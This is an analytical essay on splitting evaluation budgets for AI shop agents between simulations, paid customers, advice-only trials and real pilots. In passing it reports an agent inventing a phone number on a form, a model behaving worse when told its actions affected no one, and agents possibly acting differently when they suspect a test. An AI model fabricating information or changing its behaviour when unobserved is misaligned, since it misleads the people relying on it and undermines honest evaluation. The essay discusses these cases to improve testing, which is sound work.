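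No one has measured detection rates for shop agents, but a group can estimate them roughly from incidents in earlier pilots. If its simulation would have produced three of ten known serious faults, 30% is a fair starting estimate of the simulation's detection rate. Pilots can also raise false alarms, since an office full of AI researchers may break an agent that ordinary shoppers would not. If the pilot wrongly rejected one sound agent in ten, its value at a 30% chance of a flaw would fall to $19,500, just below its cost.

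A simulation that is worth nothing on its own may still be worth running before a pilot, because it sometimes makes the pilot unnecessary. If the chance of a flaw is 30%, the simulation would find it 9 times out of 100 and save the $20,000 cost of the pilot each time. The average saving of $1,800 wouldn't cover a $5,000 simulation but would cover a $500 one. Runs on an existing simulator are often that cheap, so it makes sense to simulate first, as is usual, even when the simulation finds nothing that the pilot would have missed.

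### Dividing the money when the question is an average

That calculation suits a flaw that either exists or doesn't. Other decisions depend on an average, such as the monthly profit of agent-run machines across a hundred planned sites, and need a different amount of data. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance, while a few well-funded attempts can show the most an agent can do.

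In a real-world trial, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded on the one full attempt, with one avoidable human intervention. This shows that an agent can do the job, but a company planning to publish 500 apps this way would still not know how many would fail.

For averages, engineers have a rule for combining a slow, accurate source with a quick, rough one, known as multi-fidelity Monte Carlo. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2016), in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, derived it for computer models, and they note that it also works when one of the sources is an experiment. Applied to shops, it gives the number of simulated runs to buy for each field unit, such as one machine at one site for one month:

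simulated runs per field unit = √[(c_field ÷ c_sim) × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

Here c_field and c_sim are the costs of a field unit and a simulated run, and ρ is the correlation between their results. (In the calculation for unseen failures, ρ is a different quantity, the similarity of users at one site.) If the correlation is 1, the simulation ranks and spaces the sites exactly as the field results do. If it is 0, the simulation gives no information about which sites do better.

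Suppose a machine-month costs $5,000 and a simulated run $100, a ratio of 50. If ρ is 0.8, the rule gives about 9 runs per machine-month and roughly halves the variance of the estimate for the same money. If ρ is 0.3, it gives about 2 runs and reduces the variance by less than 1%. Below about 0.28, the group would do better to spend the whole budget on field trials.

The group could spend all $100,000 on 20 machine-months of field data. If monthly profit typically varies by $400 between sites, its estimate of the average would be uncertain by about $89. With ρ at 0.8, it could instead buy 16 machine-months and 158 simulated runs, which would reduce the uncertainty to about $65. Getting the same precision from field data alone would take about 38 machine-months and cost $190,000.

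The group then combines the two sources as follows:

estimate = field average + α × (average of all simulated runs − average of the simulated runs matched to the field sites)

The weight α is ρ times the spread of the field results, divided by the spread of the simulated ones. Suppose the 16 real machines earned an average of $310 a month, and the simulation gave averages of $520 for those 16 sites and $480 for all 158, with a spread of $500. The weight is then 0.64, and the estimate is $310 + 0.64 × ($480 − $520), or about $284. The group adjusts its average down because the real machines happened to be at better sites than average.

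The simulation overstated profit by $210 at the matched sites, but the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels. A simulator can therefore save money even if its profit estimates are far off, as long as it correctly predicts which sites earn more. To do that, it must simulate different sites. The original Vending-Bench always simulates the same machine under the same rules, so its results can't reflect the differences between a factory and a campus, and ρ would be close to zero. AutoVend, which simulates several kinds of site, is closer to what the rule requires.

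### Finding out how well the simulation tracks the field

A group can learn ρ only from paired trials, in which it runs the same agent at a real site and in a simulation of that site. One shop supplies one pair, which is too few to calculate a correlation, and two pairs always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Even ten pairs give only a rough estimate. If they showed a correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0 and 0.9, so the simulator could be useless or excellent. With twenty pairs, the range would narrow to between about 0.2 and 0.8.

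Twenty paired machine-months would cost the whole $100,000 in the example. Engineers rarely have to spend so much of their budget on paired runs. Peherstorfer and colleagues used 100 paired runs to estimate the correlations for a model of a bending metal plate, but each run of their slow model took less than half a second. Their roughest substitute was about 270,000 times faster and had a correlation of 0.998 with the slow model. There is no reason to expect a simulated shop to match a real one nearly that closely.

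A similar difficulty arises when an AI system's work can be graded cheaply by a language model or expensively by a person. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget between the two. That division depends on how often the language model is wrong, which nobody knows until they have paid for some human grades. The paper calls this difficulty a "cold start".

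A group should buy in stages. It can start with ten field sites, run a matching simulation of each and calculate ρ. If the correlation looks high, it then buys more simulated runs; otherwise, it buys more field sites. The first ten sites still count towards the final average. Until it has the paired results, the group should assume that ρ is low. Buying 158 simulated runs with a useless simulator would waste nearly $16,000, whereas a group that wrongly assumes a low ρ can still make the saving in the next stage.

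Angelopoulos and colleagues' work also applies to reading transcripts, which can cost more than the runs. They found that a person should check a cheap grader, such as a language model, at a rate proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. If the model's squared error is nine times as large on special orders as on ordinary snack sales, a person should check special orders three times as often. The savings were largest when some items were much harder to grade than others, which is probably true of a shop's messages.

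### Designs between a simulation and a shop

Many questions need only one real ingredient, and several designs supply it for much less than the cost of a shop.

**Replaying logged conversations** is the best way to see how another model, or another set of instructions, would answer requests people have already made. It costs cents per reply, but it works for only one decision at a time, because the customer in the log can't react to a different answer. If the original agent offered a 10% discount and the new one refuses, the customer's next message no longer makes sense.

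**Paying people to be customers in a simulated shop** is better for testing how the agent handles a whole conversation, because simulated customers are usually too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, simulated customers also tended to rate the service more favourably than people did, so a group should have its paid customers do the rating as well. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a shop that serves many such customers has an extra reason to pay real people.

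People paid to act as customers need a reason to haggle, since they gain little from a discount on goods they will never receive. The group could give each person $10 to spend, deliver what they buy and let them keep the rest. At $25 per person for the money, the goods and the person's time, 200 conversations would cost $5,000. People who visit once for twenty minutes won't be as persistent as the Wall Street Journal's staff, but the group could invite the same twenty people every day for a week and let them share what they learn.

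**An agent that only advises** suits a business that already has a human manager. The agent sees the real orders, requests and stock levels and records what it would do, while the manager makes the decisions. This makes it a good first step for hiring, dismissal and other decisions that are hard to undo. Several models can also advise on the same day. If a shop makes 20 decisions a day, four models would each produce 600 recommendations in a month on the same cases, so the comparison would avoid the differences in season and location that arise between shops.

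The manager shouldn't see the advice before deciding, because it may influence the choice. The design also can't show the effects of the agent's earlier decisions. If the agent recommends buying 6,000 napkins, the storeroom will look normal the next morning because nobody bought them. The design also can't show whether customers would try to trick the agent, because they never speak to it.

Several tiny sites are better than one large one for measuring how often customers cause a problem. Andon Market cost at least $84,000 in five months, which would pay for the staff time and stock of about 18 office machines for four weeks, not counting the fridges or the cost of running the models. With the similarity between users assumed earlier (0.1), a single shop gives as much information as at most ten independent users, however many customers it has, while 18 machines with 50 users each would give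 as much as about 150. A large site is better only for studying things a small one doesn't have, such as shift workers, a landlord or a licensing office.

A group that already has a simulator may be able to open a small site quickly. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space that they built the first version of Project Vend in about three days by reusing almost all the code from Vending-Bench and replacing the simulated parts. The borrowed code later made the agent hard to restart.

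One real task with a clear end is enough to test whether an agent can deal with a particular institution. The App Store trial took ten days and cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied, so checking less often would have made the trial much cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues had also run two rehearsals that stopped just before submission, which let them fix faults without wasting Apple's reviewers' time. Similarly, a group could avoid signing a three-year lease and just test whether an agent can get a permit for outdoor seating, provided that somebody really wants the seating.

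| Design | What is real | Best when the question is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | Past requests | How another model would answer them | How the customer would have reacted |
| Paid customers, simulated shop | The conversation | Whether the agent can handle haggling and unclear requests | Suppliers, deliveries and long-standing grudges |
| Agent that only advises | Requests, stock and prices | Which model makes the best decisions on the same cases | The effects of the agent's own choices |
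| Several tiny sites | Buyers, goods and money | How often customers cause a failure | Staff, leases and officials |
| One bounded task | One institution and its rules | Whether the agent can do it at all | How often it would succeed |

These designs can also be combined. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the basic method, which pairs one cheap source with an expensive one, to several cheap sources with different costs under one budget. Peherstorfer and colleagues show that an extra source is useful for the new information it adds, so several accurate sources of the same kind can be worth less than a varied set. For example, a second sales formula would add little to the first, while fifty conversations with paid customers might add more, even though each conversation is a rougher guide to profit.

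### What three kinds of group should buy

**A frontier laboratory**, meaning a developer of the most capable models, makes decisions that affect many deployments at once. Suppose the company in the first example were choosing an agent for 100 identical shops, all of which would share the flaw. The gains and losses would be 100 times larger, but the tests would cost the same. At a 10% chance of a flaw, the pilot would be worth $1.6 million and the simulation $600,000. After a simulation that found no flaw, the pilot would still add about $1.1 million if the two tests tended to miss different flaws. The laboratory should run both tests, and probably more pilots at other kinds of site.

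A laboratory has little trouble getting simulated runs, because it owns the models and often the simulators, but it lacks new kinds of customer, because its own staff aren't typical shoppers. With $500,000, it might spend $100,000 on simulation and replays, $300,000 on fifteen $20,000 pilots outside its own offices, and $100,000 on people to read the logs. A machine in its own office is still useful. Petersson told Latent Space that the office machine gave researchers an incentive to talk to their own model, which showed them how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

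**A university group** usually has to decide which claim it can defend in a paper, not whether to launch a product, and a single shop supports very few claims. With $50,000, it could spend $12,500 on 25 simulated runs at $500 each, $5,000 on 200 paid conversations and $16,000 on 400 hours of work by a research assistant, who could run an advice-only trial in a campus shop and read the transcripts. The university's ethics board will probably need to approve the paid conversations and the shop trial.

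The remaining $16,500 would run one office machine for twelve weeks, with about $5,900 left for the fridge and model usage. One machine would produce only anecdotes. If nine other universities each ran one with the same scaffold and rules, and simulated their own sites, there would be ten paired trials. Ten pairs would give only a preliminary estimate of ρ, but nobody has published one.

**A public institute**, such as a government body that tests AI systems, often needs to know whether agents can do something before many people start using them for it, and bounded real tasks suit that purpose. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such tests give policymakers time to prepare. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. An institute that finds an agent able to obtain licences should also warn the licensing office before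 publishing.

The institute is also well placed to fund work that benefits everyone but doesn't repay any one funder. With $300,000, it might spend $100,000 on twenty bounded tasks at $5,000 each, including staff time, and $100,000 on twenty paired machine-months whose results it publishes. A company that paid for and published those pairs would give its competitors a free estimate of ρ. The institute could spend the last $100,000 collecting, cleaning and storing logs from other people's pilots. All three budgets are illustrative, and a group with a pressing decision should recalculate them from its own stakes. Whatever the split, a pilot should go ahead only if the host can bear the worst case.

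### What shared pilot logs would change

Shared logs would mainly make paired trials cheaper. If the operators of twenty past pilots released their sales, prices, stock records and model versions, another group could simulate each site. At $100 a run, twenty matching runs would cost $2,000, compared with $100,000 for twenty new machine-months. The group would still have to set up the simulator for each site and use the model that ran the shop, which its developer may no longer offer. Pilots in which staff often stepped in, or changed the model halfway through, would be hard to match with a simulation.

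More readers would also find more problems in the logs. The logs of the App Store trial showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form when it could have asked for one. Apple approved the app anyway, so the outcome alone would not have revealed this. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs and warn that no single analysis is sure to catch everything, because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they skim the agents' messages in Slack, sometimes have a model read them, and are probably missing things too.

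Releasing logs could compromise the privacy of the customers and staff who wrote many of the messages. Removing names may not be enough, because coworkers may remember who ordered an unusual item. Published logs may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise a replayed incident. An archive could give approved researchers access to most of the records and hold back the rest for fresh tests.

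With good logs, some groups would no longer need their own office machine and could spend the money on places the archive doesn't cover.

### Reality as the final test, or reproducibility first

Researchers disagree about whether evidence from pilots or from simulation should count for more. In the Latent Space interview with Andon Labs' founders, "Reality: The Final Eval", Backlund said that humans are "out of distribution", meaning they do things the simulation never produces. The onion contract and the cloned Slack profile support his claim. Fan and colleagues put reproducibility first and object that suppliers played by a language model add noise.

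Backlund's other argument is that a model might treat the real world as a simulation and carry over its bad habits. Andon Labs found that a model in Vending-Bench behaved worse when told that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. A pilot in a real shop reduces this problem by removing many of the clues that suggest a simulation, but an agent may still suspect a test, especially if its customers spend the day trying to trick it. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming impractical. They thought this did little harm in a test of ability, but in a test of honesty it could change the result.

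Reproducibility matters most for patterns that appear only in large amounts of data. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers in E-Commerce Bench, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining prices down over the year. A real shop would take many years to place that many repeat orders, and the model would change several times during that period.

The allocation rule gives the effect of the disagreement on a budget, because noise in a simulator lowers ρ. Suppose a simulator would have a correlation of 0.8 with the field if it had no noise, but chance accounts for half of the variance between its runs. Its correlation falls to about 0.57. At a cost ratio of 50, it cuts the variance of the estimate by 18%, compared with 49% for a noise-free version, so Fan and colleagues are right that noise is expensive.

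Removing noise from a simulator can also remove real differences between shops. If a fixed-rule simulator has no customers who haggle, and so its correlation with the field is only 0.5, it saves 12%. The noisy simulator is then the better purchase, even though no two of its runs give the same result. These correlations are invented, and the fixed-rule simulator would be the better purchase if haggling made little difference to profit.

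Neither position holds as a general rule. Making a simulator more repeatable doesn't establish ρ, so judging whether the simulator is any good ultimately requires real-world results. But one real shop can't establish ρ either, and it can't rank models, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues accept for real-world tests in general. The founders of Andon Labs also use simulation. They told Latent Space that they run Vending-Bench about ten times per model, and Observer reports that they want to use lessons from the shop to improve benchmarks.

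A test could settle the remaining dispute over which kind of simulator tracks real shops better. Given records from twenty real sites, a group could simulate each site twice, once with suppliers and customers that follow fixed rules and once with a language model playing them, then compare how well each set of results correlates with the site records. At $100 a run, the forty runs would cost $4,000.
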